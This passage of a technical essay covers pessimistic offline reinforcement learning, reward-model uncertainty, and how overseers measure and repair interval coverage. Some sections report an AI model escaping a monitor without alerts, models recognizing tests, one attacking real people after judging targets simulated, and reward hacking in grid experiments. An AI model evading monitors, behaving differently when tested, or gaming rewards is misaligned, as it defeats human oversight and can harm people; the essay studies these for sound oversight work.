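In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) applied pessimism to a learned model of the environment. They train a policy inside this model on the reward $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's error. They prove that a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its true return, provided $u$ is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. In the version of the theorem they prefer, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 give $\lambda=99$. An estimated error of 0.01 then lowers the reward by 0.99. Their implementation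 instead estimates the error "by heuristics", using the learned model's predicted variance. It outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a heuristic estimate.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several such penalties with the learned model's true error. In simulated runs of a hopping robot, the variance across an ensemble correlated most strongly with the error. The successful penalties were sometimes small far from the data, which is appropriate where the model is still accurate. But a penalty can rise and fall with the error and still be too small everywhere, so correlation alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise.

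*Conservative Q-learning*, also from 2020, needs no posterior. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of the actions the policy would choose and raises the values of the actions in the data. For one state with freely adjustable values, minimizing half the squared error plus $\alpha$ times this term gives

$$Q(a)=\hat\mu(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability of choosing $a$ and $p(a)$ is the action's share of the data. In the example above, B makes up 2 of 102 trials. If the policy always chose B and $\alpha$ were 0.02, the penalty would be 1. With a hundred times as many trials in the same proportions, B's standard error would fall from 0.35 to 0.035, but the penalty would still be 1. It measures how unusual the policy's choice is, so the penalized value has no stated level of coverage.

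*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists published results on nine simulated locomotion tasks. Conservative Q-learning scores 78 on average, compared with 93 for a method that uses a large ensemble of Q-functions.

### Why ensemble members need separate targets

The simplest ensemble penalty uses the lowest of the members' estimates. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this minimum as only a proxy for a lower confidence bound and adds that ensembles often mix epistemic uncertainty with noise. Even if the $N$ members were exact, independent draws from a correct posterior, coverage would depend on $N$. Averaged over the prior, the truth would be equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ values, so the minimum would lie below it with probability $N/(N+1)$. This coverage is 67% for two members and reaches 95% only with 19.

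Ensembles of Q-functions raise a further problem, because each member's training target depends on estimated future values. Many methods give all members the same cautious target, such as the ensemble's average minus its standard deviation. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed that sharing a target can turn the penalty into a bonus, because changing a network's value in one state also changes its values elsewhere, sometimes in the opposite direction.

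For example, suppose the errors in two states have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the estimate for some action depends on the first error minus half the second. Shared targets combine the standard deviations and give a penalty of $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$. Subtracting this *raises* the estimate by 0.5. If each member instead learns from its own estimates, the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined error, which can never be negative. For independent errors, it is $\sqrt{1^2+(0.5\times3)^2}\approx1.8$.

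Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data. After excluding runs in which learning might diverge, they found 221 in which shared targets produced a bonus somewhere. They then compared shared and separate targets on tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. In the two largest mazes, ensembles of 64 members with separate targets scored 73 and 71, while the best earlier scores they list were 40 and 48. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely, although the two implementations differed by just two lines of code. Ensembles whose members share most of a network need less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings.

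In these mazes, the researchers subtracted 4 or 8 ensemble standard deviations. Subtracting 1.64 would give a 95% bound if the errors were normal and the ensemble's spread were accurate. They tuned their multiplier for performance, so it doesn't correspond to a known coverage level. When the data came only from expert behavior, or when small deviations had large effects, they sometimes also needed a term like the one in conservative Q-learning. They suggest that an ensemble can't predict the values of poor actions if its training data contain none.

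### Task scores and measured coverage

Upadhyay's method divides ensemble disagreement by a scale factor calculated from held-out data. The factor comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out cases to set the size of an interval. Here the errors are the differences

$$\big|r+\gamma \hat V(s')-\hat V(s)\big|,$$

which measure whether successive value estimates agree with each other. They are a poor test of whether the estimates match the true returns. If every value were 10 too high and $\gamma$ were 0.99, each difference inside the bars would change by only 0.1. Upadhyay is explicit that the result is a global scale factor and not a guarantee for each state. A single factor also can't repair an ensemble that understates uncertainty for B but not for A.

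The paper evaluates the penalty by task scores, which are a poor substitute for coverage. A larger penalty can only raise a lower bound's coverage for given estimates, but in a test with one random seed, subtracting one ensemble standard deviation lowered the score from 58 to 14 on a hopping task and from 83 to 77 on a walking task. The final method used no such penalty on the hopping task and half a standard deviation on the other tasks.

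*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests calibration rather than coverage. It checks whether value predictions match their targets on average among states with similar predicted values.

Researchers do measure coverage in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. *DOLCE* (2025) measures it on 100 simulated datasets per setting while increasing the share of cases in which the data offer no support for the new policy's actions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) tested intervals for individual outcomes under a new policy. With a 90% target, two versions of the intervals contained 89.6% and 94.1% of 5,000 test outcomes.

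Some of these tests are small. *PERRY* (2025) reports the coverage of 95% intervals over only 50 repetitions, so its coverage estimate is rough, like those from the TabPFN tests.

Good coverage in off-policy evaluation also doesn't establish the premise of the pessimism theorem. Off-policy evaluation applies bounds to a policy chosen in advance, but pessimistic training uses the bounds to choose the policy, so those bounds must hold for whichever actions training selects.

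### Leaving out the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that a Bayesian agent should often do without the penalty. They consider a choice between two slot machines. The data show that one pays out half the time and include nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the familiar machine. Their agent maximizes average reward over an approximate posterior and keeps learning after deployment, so it tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the penalized agent if the unknown machine is bad and much better if it is good.

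The full method was competitive with leading conservative methods on 33 benchmark datasets and set new records on seven of them. It did best on low-quality data, where the recorded actions leave the most room for improvement. It still relies on ensemble disagreement to decide when the model's predictions have become too unreliable to continue a simulation.

The argument is convincing when a bad trial does little harm. If a gambler has 100 plays and already knows a machine that pays out half the time, trying a machine that never pays out ten times loses five expected wins, while finding one that always pays out could gain 50. But an overseer can't count on learning from a trial that deletes the backups.

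*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and adds uncertainty as a bonus, so that an agent seeks out behavior from which it can learn people's preferences. Its theoretical guarantee assumes well-calibrated Gaussian process models, but its experiments use ensembles. Optimistic methods can therefore have the same gap between the uncertainty estimates a theorem assumes and those used in practice.

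### Discounting rewards by measured uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies a similar idea to agents that can explore but receive a flawed reward. Instead of subtracting a penalty, the method divides an action's average estimated value $\bar Q$ by a number that grows with uncertainty:

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\bar Q(s,a)}{1+\lambda\,(\alpha\,\sigma_m+\beta\,\sigma_h)} .$$

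Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between annotators, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Singha assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most $f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$ for some increasing function $f$. This assumption plays the same role as Jin and colleagues' premise, and it helps only if $f$ is small when both disagreements are small. The discount doesn't account for errors that the ensemble and the annotators share, a problem that reward model ensembles also had. Singha also proves that a version of the learning rule converges, but the proof would hold even if the discounts were wrong.

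Division also has the wrong effect on negative values. With the paper's settings, the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with an estimated value of −10 and both disagreements equal to 1 gets a score of −3.3, so the agent prefers it to an action with an estimated value of −5 and no disagreement. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values.

In the main experiments, an agent moves around a grid where the goal gives a reward of 10 and traps give a reward of 4 but harm the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard Q-learning agent entered traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with 274 times for Singha's method. Conservative Q-learning didn't help, with 4,367 visits. This makes sense because it penalizes unfamiliar actions, and the traps were familiar to the agent.

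An agent could avoid the traps without completing the task. On the smallest grid, the new method's average true return was −4.0, which an agent would get by taking all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and never reaching the goal. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the averages it gives for them, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

The annotators were simulated, and their design partly built in the method's assumption that annotators disagree more where the reward is wrong. One annotator's ratings had noise with a standard deviation of 1 in traps, where the reward was wrong, and 0.2 elsewhere. This raised the typical disagreement in traps from about 0.2 to 0.6. Discounting by ensemble disagreement alone still gave some protection. On the smallest grid, it reduced trap visits from 16 to 4, and adding the annotators reduced them to about zero. Singha attributes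 the ensemble's remaining failures to "spurious agreement" among its members.

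## Measuring coverage in a working oversight system

To measure how often an interval or lower bound holds, an overseer has to specify the quantity it should bound, find cases where the true value is known, redraw the data and retrain, and count how many times it holds. The overseer then repeats the count for each type of case and after optimization.

### Known cases and repeated training

Trivedi and Nord use the term *construct drift* for supporting a claim about one quantity with uncertainty computed for another. A reward model's interval might refer to the probability that an annotator prefers a response, to an expert's opinion of it, or to the harm it later causes. Comparisons between responses don't determine the absolute level of a score, so a better target is the difference between a response's score and that of a reference answer to the same prompt.

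| Source of the true value | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated truth, such as a large reward model that labels all the data | Unlimited cases, and fresh labels for every redrawn dataset | May be simpler than real preferences |
| Stronger judge, such as a panel of experts | Works on real responses | May share the reward model's errors |
| Later outcomes, such as whether a code change caused a failure | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Slow, and missing for actions the system blocked |

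Particle physicists already run such tests with simulated truths. In a *multiclosure test*, as Haußmann and colleagues describe it, researchers generate many synthetic datasets from a known reference model, repeat the full fitting procedure on each, and then compare the errors with the stated uncertainties. The average squared error divided by the stated variance should be about 1. A ratio of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as the stated uncertainty, which a count of hits alone wouldn't reveal.

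Testing a single trained model on many responses requires less computation but measures only how often that model's intervals are right. This may be what an overseer most wants to know about a deployed model, but the rate can change when developers retrain it. The hits also share one training dataset, so they aren't independent. Suppose an overseer retrains a model 10 times and tests each version on 200 responses. If hits within a version have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, and the 2,000 checks contain about as much information as 96 independent ones.

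### Truths drawn from the prior

An overseer that uses simulated truths has to decide which ones to simulate. The standard method is *simulation-based calibration*, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues designed to find errors in Bayesian computation (*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, 2018). It draws a truth from the prior, simulates data from that truth, and takes draws from the computed posterior. If the computation is exact, the truth is equally likely to take any rank among those draws, so a histogram of the ranks over many repetitions should be flat. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow on average, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

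In the earlier example with one normal observation, the exact posterior passes this test, although its 95% interval has only 41% coverage when the true value is 3. Values that extreme are rare under the prior, so they barely affect the test result. Talts and colleagues acknowledge that the method checks the computation and doesn't guarantee that the posterior will cover the truth in any single case or that the model is right.

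Even a procedure that ignores the data can pass simulation-based calibration (SBC). If it always returns the prior, the true value and the posterior draws come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. With a standard normal prior, its 95% interval is always ±1.96, which has 100% coverage when the true value is 1 and 0% when it is 3. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) recommends also ranking the true value by the likelihood it gives the data, which exposes this fault. The paper adds that biases in opposite directions can cancel out, and that a wide prior can hide a small region where the computation fails.

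The overseer could instead choose which truths to test. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) suggests that a designed exploration of the prior would be more efficient than random draws. In the normal example, testing the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would reveal the problem immediately. Apart from simulation error, the coverage at any tested truth is an upper limit on worst-case coverage, which is the lowest coverage across all truths in the class. A finite list of tests can't give a lower limit without further assumptions about the truths in between.

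### Truths that fit the data

It is impossible to test every possible true parameter value, and the data already rule out many of them. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore draw true values from the posterior given the real data. They simulate a new dataset from each value and compute a posterior from the real and simulated data together. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this revealed a computational error that draws from the prior had missed even with many repetitions. But the method tests only the computation, so an exact posterior based on a bad prior would pass.

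Measuring the coverage of the original interval requires analyzing each simulated dataset with the original prior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an exact posterior is then generally miscalibrated. Its formula for the same normal example gives the middle column of this table.

| Observation $X$ | Coverage averaged over truths drawn from the posterior | Coverage if the truth equals $X$ |
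|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 92% | 78% |
| 4 | 74% | 11% |

The 74% result is a useful warning that the interval depends heavily on the prior. It is still far too optimistic if the truth is 4, because the posterior after observing 4 gives truths of 4 or more a probability of only 0.2%. An overseer who draws test cases from the posterior being tested will rarely draw the cases that the posterior wrongly rules out.

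Andrews, Essig Aberg and Shapiro (2026), in *A Bayesian Critic for Frequentist Procedures*, reduce this problem by giving the choice of truths to a separate *critic*, with its own prior. By default, the critic uses the *Bayesian bootstrap*:

1. Give every observation in the real dataset a random positive weight, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The weighted dataset is one candidate for the true distribution.
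2. Calculate the quantity of interest under that candidate.
3. Draw many datasets of the original size from the candidate, apply the procedure to each, and count how often its interval contains the quantity.
4. Repeat with new weights.

The result is a distribution of coverage over candidate truths. The critic's *doubt* is the share of candidates for which coverage falls short by more than a chosen margin, here 5 percentage points. In a voting experiment with 16,181 people, the doubt about a standard 95% interval for the effect of a phone call was zero. Across 36 published sets of randomized trials, doubt about the original 95% intervals averaged 14%. It averaged 29% in the third of studies where single observations had the most influence.

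The critic can also reject intervals whose coverage theorems rely on false assumptions. One interval for the effect of schooling on earnings is valid only if several ways of estimating the effect agree exactly. The estimates rarely agreed in the simulated data, so the interval was often empty. The critic gave a 91% probability that the interval's coverage was below 5%.

High doubt is a reason to reject a coverage claim, but low doubt doesn't prove it, since someone with a different prior may consider other truths plausible. Andrews and colleagues also require independent observations, although one observation can be a whole cluster. An overseer with preference data could therefore give all of an annotator's labels the same weight instead of reweighting each comparison separately. The main obstacle is computation. The voting example used 200 candidates with 500 datasets each, and doing the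 same for an ensemble of five reward models would take 500,000 training runs.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose intervals with a stated level of 95% contain the true value in 180 of 200 independent cases. Measured coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%, so the claim of 95% fails. If the claim were true, a result this low would occur about 0.3% of the time. If the intervals contained the true value in 190 cases, the result would be consistent with the claim, but also with coverage as low as 91%.

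Stricter claims need many more cases. If 300 cases produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same $3/n$ bound that applied to unseen exceptions. Over a million decisions, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. Supporting a claim of 99.9% coverage takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

An average can also hide a bad group. If coverage is 99% for nine tenths of cases and 59% for the rest, the average is

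$$0.9\times99\%+0.1\times59\%=95\% .$$

In a sample of 200, the smaller group would have about 20 cases and 12 hits. Even with so few cases, the confidence interval for its coverage runs only from 39% to 78%, so checking the group separately would expose the failure. But an overseer who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if every interval is sound. New cases from any group that fails would show whether the failure is real.

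Groups chosen in advance can also miss the bad cases, especially if a policy has learned to produce an unusual kind of response that nobody thought to list. The overseer should therefore sample the optimized policy's highest-scoring outputs as a separate group.

### Harms nobody records and errors the judge shares

Neither a count nor the critic can account for a harm that never occurs in the test. The critic's weights only redistribute probability among observed cases, so a type of response missing from the dataset has probability zero under every candidate truth.

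Some harms go unnoticed. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a monitor read a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected simulated environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of all episodes. An overseer who relied on alerts to identify failures would have counted those escapes as safe.

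The institute (AISI) checked another of its monitors, which looks for cheating, against examples that people had identified by hand. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Similarly, if a judge misses a fifth of all interval failures and raises no false alarms, measured coverage of 95% means true coverage of about 94%. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the miss rate, which examples identified by hand may understate if people overlook the same failures as the judge.

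A judge's errors can make measured coverage too low or too high. Suppose an interval has exact 95% coverage with normal errors, and the judge has independent errors of the same size. The interval will contain the judge's value only 83% of the time, so a sound interval appears to fail. Shared errors can make coverage look too high. In the earlier example of annotators who overrated confident-sounding answers, a judge with the same bias would have measured 95% coverage after 1,000 ratings, when true coverage was 11%.

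### Systems that recognize a test

Coverage measured in a test may also be wrong because the AI system behaves differently during the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt behavior accordingly, for instance by acting more safely. A reward model only scores text, so the main concern is the system that writes the text. If that system avoids risky responses during a test, the overseer measures coverage on responses that differ from those in deployment.

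AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the decline was faster than they had expected.

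A model can consider that it's in a test without acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show how far test results are off. Suppose 300 episodes produce no harm. If we pessimistically count only the 4% in which the model didn't consider that it was in a test, 12 episodes remain, and the harm rate could be as high as 22%, compared with 1% if we count all 300.

The direction of the error is uncertain too. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but offered little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior. Test awareness doesn't always come with better behavior. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*,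 Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

More realistic tests help somewhat. After AISI improved its test environment, models couldn't reliably distinguish ordinary deployment tasks run inside it from real deployment data. When asked, they could still tell alignment tests from harmless deployment data, because the tasks were recognizable as tests. An overseer can reduce this problem by auditing a random sample of real outputs after deployment, although real use may contain few of the dangerous situations that tests create on purpose.

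### An audit of a penalized reward

Suppose a developer trains five reward models and rewards a policy with their mean score minus 1.64 times the standard deviation of their scores. The developer claims that this penalized score is a 95% lower bound on the true reward. Each score is the difference between a response's score and that of a reference answer to the same prompt. The true reward is the log-odds that an expert prefers the response over the reference answer, which puts it on the same scale as the models' Bradley–Terry scores.

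The audit first uses a large reward model as the simulated truth. This model labels 200 redrawn datasets, and the developer trains a new ensemble on each, which takes 1,000 training runs. Each ensemble then scores one new response, which gives 200 independent checks of coverage. Next, the developer trains the ensemble on real labels and asks 100 experts to compare each of 200 ordinary responses with its reference answer. Even with these 20,000 judgments, the measured rewards have a standard error of at least 0.2 points, which the developer must allow for when calculating coverage. Finally, the system writes 100 responses to each of 200 new prompts, and for each prompt, experts judge the response with the highest penalized score.

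| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| 180 hits in 200 with the simulated truth | Rejecting the 95% claim before paying any experts. The judge is exact here, so the fault lies in the prior, the model or the approximation. |
| 190 hits with the simulated truth, but 150 with experts | Rejecting the bound for expert-judged quality. Fresh labels from the original annotators would show whether they want something different from the experts or the simulation was too easy. |
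| 190 hits in both, but only 12 of 20 on medical questions | Sending medical responses to people, and testing more of them. The bound remains plausible for other types with enough cases. |
| 190 hits on ordinary responses, but 120 after selection | Using the bound to monitor ordinary responses, but not to choose among 100 candidates. |
| About 190 hits in every check, and no type that fails | Using the bound for these types of response and for selection from up to 100 candidates, with coverage of probably at least 91%. It wouldn't justify a claim of 99.9%, or any claim about harms that the experts can't see. |

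Even the best result would apply only to the amount of optimization tested. If errors are independent and all candidates are equally good, a margin that gives 95% coverage for the highest-scoring of 100 candidates gives 0.6% for the highest-scoring of 10,000. Before relying on the bound for a policy trained with reinforcement learning, the developer would need new expert judgments of that policy's outputs.

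## Repairing intervals that cover too rarely

When an overseer's intervals fail an audit, the right repair depends on why they are too narrow, and a repair for one fault can make another worse.

### Widening every interval

The simplest repair is to multiply the width of every interval by the same number. The overseer takes cases with known true values, finds the smallest multiplier at which the intervals contain 95% of those values, and uses it for new cases. If the errors are normally distributed and the original intervals contain 80%, the multiplier is about 1.5. This restores average coverage for cases like those tested.

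A single multiplier widens sound intervals by the same factor as bad ones. Suppose half of a set of 95% intervals have the right width and the other half are three times too narrow, so that overall coverage is 72%. Multiplying every width by 2.5 raises overall coverage to 95%, but the bad half still covers only 90%, and the sound half is now 2.5 times as wide as necessary.

The multiplier also depends on the truth. In the earlier example with one normal observation, restoring 95% coverage takes a multiplier of 1.7 if the true value is 3 and 2.0 if it is 4. Szabó and colleagues' theorem on inflated balls guarantees that one constant works for a whole class of truths, but doesn't specify its value.

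### Repairs for a wrong likelihood

If the posterior has the right center but the wrong width, the sandwich covariance gives the correct width. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered at the maximum likelihood estimate, with this covariance. In large samples, this generally lowers the expected loss from inferences about the pseudo-true value.

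Sriram (2015) tested a version of this repair in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*. Quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile of the outcome for given inputs, such as the value that a quarter of outcomes fall below. The usual Bayesian method uses a likelihood that finds the right quantile but rarely describes the data. Sriram first computes the ordinary posterior and records its mean and covariance, then builds a normal likelihood from that mean and the sandwich covariance and combines it with the prior to get a new posterior.

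With 2,000 observations, the ordinary intervals for the 25% quantile covered the true value only 57% to 72% of the time in the two worst simulated settings. The correction raised coverage to between 92% and 97% and roughly doubled the intervals' length. In another setting, the ordinary intervals were too wide, with 100% coverage, and the correction halved their length.

In the earlier example of annotators who gave 20 correlated labels each, the same repair would widen the intervals by a factor of 1.7 and raise coverage from 75% to 95%. It requires the record of who gave each label and enough annotators to estimate the correlation. Like the full Laplace approximation, it is practical for a reward model's last layer but not for all the weights of a large network.

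*Bagging* gets a similar result by repeated fitting. The analyst draws $M$ observations with replacement from the original $n$, computes a posterior, repeats this many times and averages the posteriors. With $V$ and $D$ as before and $c=M/n$, the averaged posterior has covariance

$$\frac{1}{cn}\left(V^{-1}+V^{-1}DV^{-1}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary posterior's covariance, and the second is the sandwich covariance, which appears because the posterior's center moves from one resampled dataset to the next. In the earlier case, the analyst assumes a variance of 1 when it is really 4, so $V=1$ and $D=4$. With $M=n$, the bagged variance is $5/n$ instead of the correct $4/n$, and coverage rises from 67% to 97%. Setting $M=1.25n$ gives exactly $4/n$. The analyst can estimate this $M$ by comparing the ordinary and bagged variances.

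Fan and colleagues reduce the computation bagging needs by computing a mean-field approximation for each resampled dataset. Each approximation ignores correlations between weights, but the centers of the approximations vary together across datasets, so averaging the approximations recovers the correlations. They prove that with $M=n$ the resulting credible sets are never overconfident about the pseudo-true value in large samples, provided the model has a fixed number of parameters and no approximated hidden variables.

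They also suggest halving the bagged variances when the model is correct, but this can make them much too small. For the two weights with correlation 0.95 in the earlier example, the correct variance is 1 and the bagged variance is about 1.10, so halving it gives about 0.55.

In Fan and colleagues' tests on small neural networks, bagging with ten refits raised the coverage of 95% prediction intervals from about 93% to 95%. The researchers measured coverage on the training data, and the intervals were for noisy outcomes, so the result doesn't show how well bagged intervals cover the underlying function. For a reward model, the main drawback is having to refit it repeatedly. An overseer would also have to resample by annotator instead of by label.

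*Tempering* gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In the example with a variance of 4, $\eta=1/4$ corrects the interval's width exactly. With several parameters, a single exponent can't widen the intervals that are too narrow and also narrow those that are too wide.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the exponent with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate $\eta$, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the observations so far, and measures how badly individual draws from that posterior predict the next observation. It selects the $\eta$ with the smallest total loss. Because draws are scored individually, a mixture of bad models that predicts well only on average gets a high loss. Such a mixture caused the failure in their regression example. SafeBayes is meant to make the posterior concentrate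 on good models, but it doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. It also requires computing a posterior for each candidate $\eta$ at each step through the data.

Tempering gives the prior more influence, so it can make coverage worse when the prior is causing the low coverage. In the one-observation example, setting $\eta=1/2$ widens the interval but lowers coverage at a true value of 3 from 41% to 12%.

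### Learning a separate cutoff for each possible truth

A method called Frequentist-Bayes, or FreB, can repair a bad prior. Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, describe four steps:

1. Learn a posterior from training data, and use its density at a value $\theta$ as a score for how plausible $\theta$ is.
2. Take separate calibration cases with known truths. For each possible $\theta$, learn the cutoff that this score exceeds in 95% of datasets when $\theta$ is the truth.
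3. For new data, keep every $\theta$ whose score exceeds its own cutoff.
4. Check coverage across the range of truths with further labeled cases.

An ordinary credible set applies the same cutoff to every $\theta$. The table shows how FreB would change the intervals in the one-observation example if it learned the cutoffs perfectly.

| Method | Interval if $X=0$ | Interval if $X=3$ | Coverage at $\theta=3$ |
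|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | −1.39 to 1.39 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 41% |
| Tempered posterior, $\eta=1/2$ | −1.60 to 1.60 | −0.60 to 2.60 | 12% |
| FreB | −1.64 to 1.64 | 0.43 to 4.64 | 95% |
| Usual confidence interval | −1.96 to 1.96 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 95% |

The FreB interval is shorter than the usual confidence interval when the data agree with the prior, and slightly longer when they don't. Its coverage is honest because it is 95% for every $\theta$.

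Carzon and colleagues tested FreB on simulated particle showers from gamma rays. They trained a model on showers from one astronomical source, and its 90% credible sets covered 86% of the true values for that source. Coverage fell to 81% for a second source and 73% for a hypothetical dark-matter signal, which produced more of the high-energy rays that were rare in training. FreB raised coverage to 90% for all three.

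The calibration cases can have a different mix of truths from the new cases, but they must include the whole range of interest. They must also come from the same likelihood, meaning that a given truth produces data in the same way. A reward model makes both requirements hard to meet. The true reward is hidden, so an overseer would need a simulated truth or an expert's judgment. And optimization can break the second requirement. Before training, a response with a true reward of zero might usually look mediocre, but the optimized policy may produce zero-reward responses that look excellent. Cutoffs learned from the first kind wouldn't be valid for the second. (This is an inference, since Carzon and colleagues studied physics and astronomy.)

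### Conformal prediction on nine scores

*Conformal prediction* needs only observed outcomes, not a true parameter. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) combines it with a Bayesian model by using the model's predictive density as a score. A high score means the outcome was plausible under the model.

Suppose an overseer wants 80% intervals for experts' ratings of responses. A model trained on other data gives each of nine held-out ratings a predictive density:

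0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.39.

With $n$ scores and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, counting from the lowest. Here that is position 2, so the cutoff is 0.12. For a new response, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The conformal interval is the range where the density is at least 0.12, which runs from 4.45 to 7.55. The model's own 80% interval runs from 4.72 to 7.28.

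The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that changing the order of the ten cases wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If exchangeability holds, the new rating's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, and the interval misses the rating only if that rank is one of the two lowest. That happens 20% of the time, whatever the prior, the likelihood or the quality of the approximation, so a poor model only makes the interval wider. A 95% interval needs at least 19 scores, because with fewer the method has to allow every possible rating.

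This version is called *split* conformal prediction because it sets some data aside for calibration. *Full* conformal prediction uses all the data for both fitting and calibration, but it must recompute the posterior for every candidate outcome. With 100 candidate ratings, that means computing 100 posteriors for each new response.

The conformal guarantee applies to annotators' ratings, which may differ from the true reward. If annotators overrate confident-sounding answers, the intervals will still contain the inflated ratings as often as promised. Noise in the ratings also limits how informative the intervals are to an overseer. If 73% of people prefer the first of two responses, predicting only the first is wrong 27% of the time, so a 90% prediction set will often have to include both.

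The guarantee also applies only to marginal coverage, which is averaged over new cases and calibration sets. Hullman, Wu and colleagues warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that people sometimes mistake it for a guarantee about the case at hand. With any one set of 100 calibration cases, the actual coverage of a 95% interval typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points.

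No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a prompt is so rare that it almost certainly doesn't appear in the data. The data would look the same whatever its ratings were, so an interval guaranteed to contain its rating 90% of the time would have to include almost every possible rating. This resembles Low's argument about narrow spikes. Some variants aim for coverage within groups chosen in advance, which requires enough calibration cases from each group.

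An optimized policy violates exchangeability because its responses come from a different distribution than the calibration data. Hullman and colleagues list two kinds of variant for data whose distribution shifts. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If a type of response makes up 1% of the calibration data and 50% of the policy's output, each case of that type gets a weight of 50. This restores average coverage if the weights are right and the same response would still get the same ratings. It can't help with a type of response that is missing from the calibration data.

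The other kind adjusts the cutoff after each observed miss. It usually guarantees that the share of misses approaches the chosen level in the long run, but it doesn't protect the next case, and misses have to happen before it can correct for them. That may be acceptable when a miss means a misjudged essay, but not when it means deleted backups.

### Right width, wrong target

The sandwich correction, bagging and tempering do not change the pseudo-true value. In the earlier example, annotators overrated an answer by 0.1, and 10,000 ratings gave an interval of ±0.02. That interval would have to be about 6 times as wide to cover the true quality 95% of the time. A million ratings would give a narrower interval, which would have to be 52 times as wide, so no constant multiplier works for every sample size.

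Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian who knew the distribution of the data exactly would act on the pseudo-true value. They find that the posterior concentrates on that value only under special priors, in which misspecification is negligible and large errors are very unlikely. If the data show that the model is wrong, mixing even a tiny share of a broader prior into such a prior prevents this concentration.

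They also construct an interval for the true value that widens as the statistical model fits worse. Suppose annotators, experts and later outcomes give estimates of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 points for a new AI model's improvement, each so precise that only bias can explain the differences. With equal weights, the 95% interval is 0.8 ± 0.66. The interval's coverage is an average over a prior, and it relies on the assumption that the three biases average zero and are equally likely to point in any direction. If all three sources had the same bias, they would agree perfectly and the interval would have zero width, a weakness it shares with ensembles of reward models.

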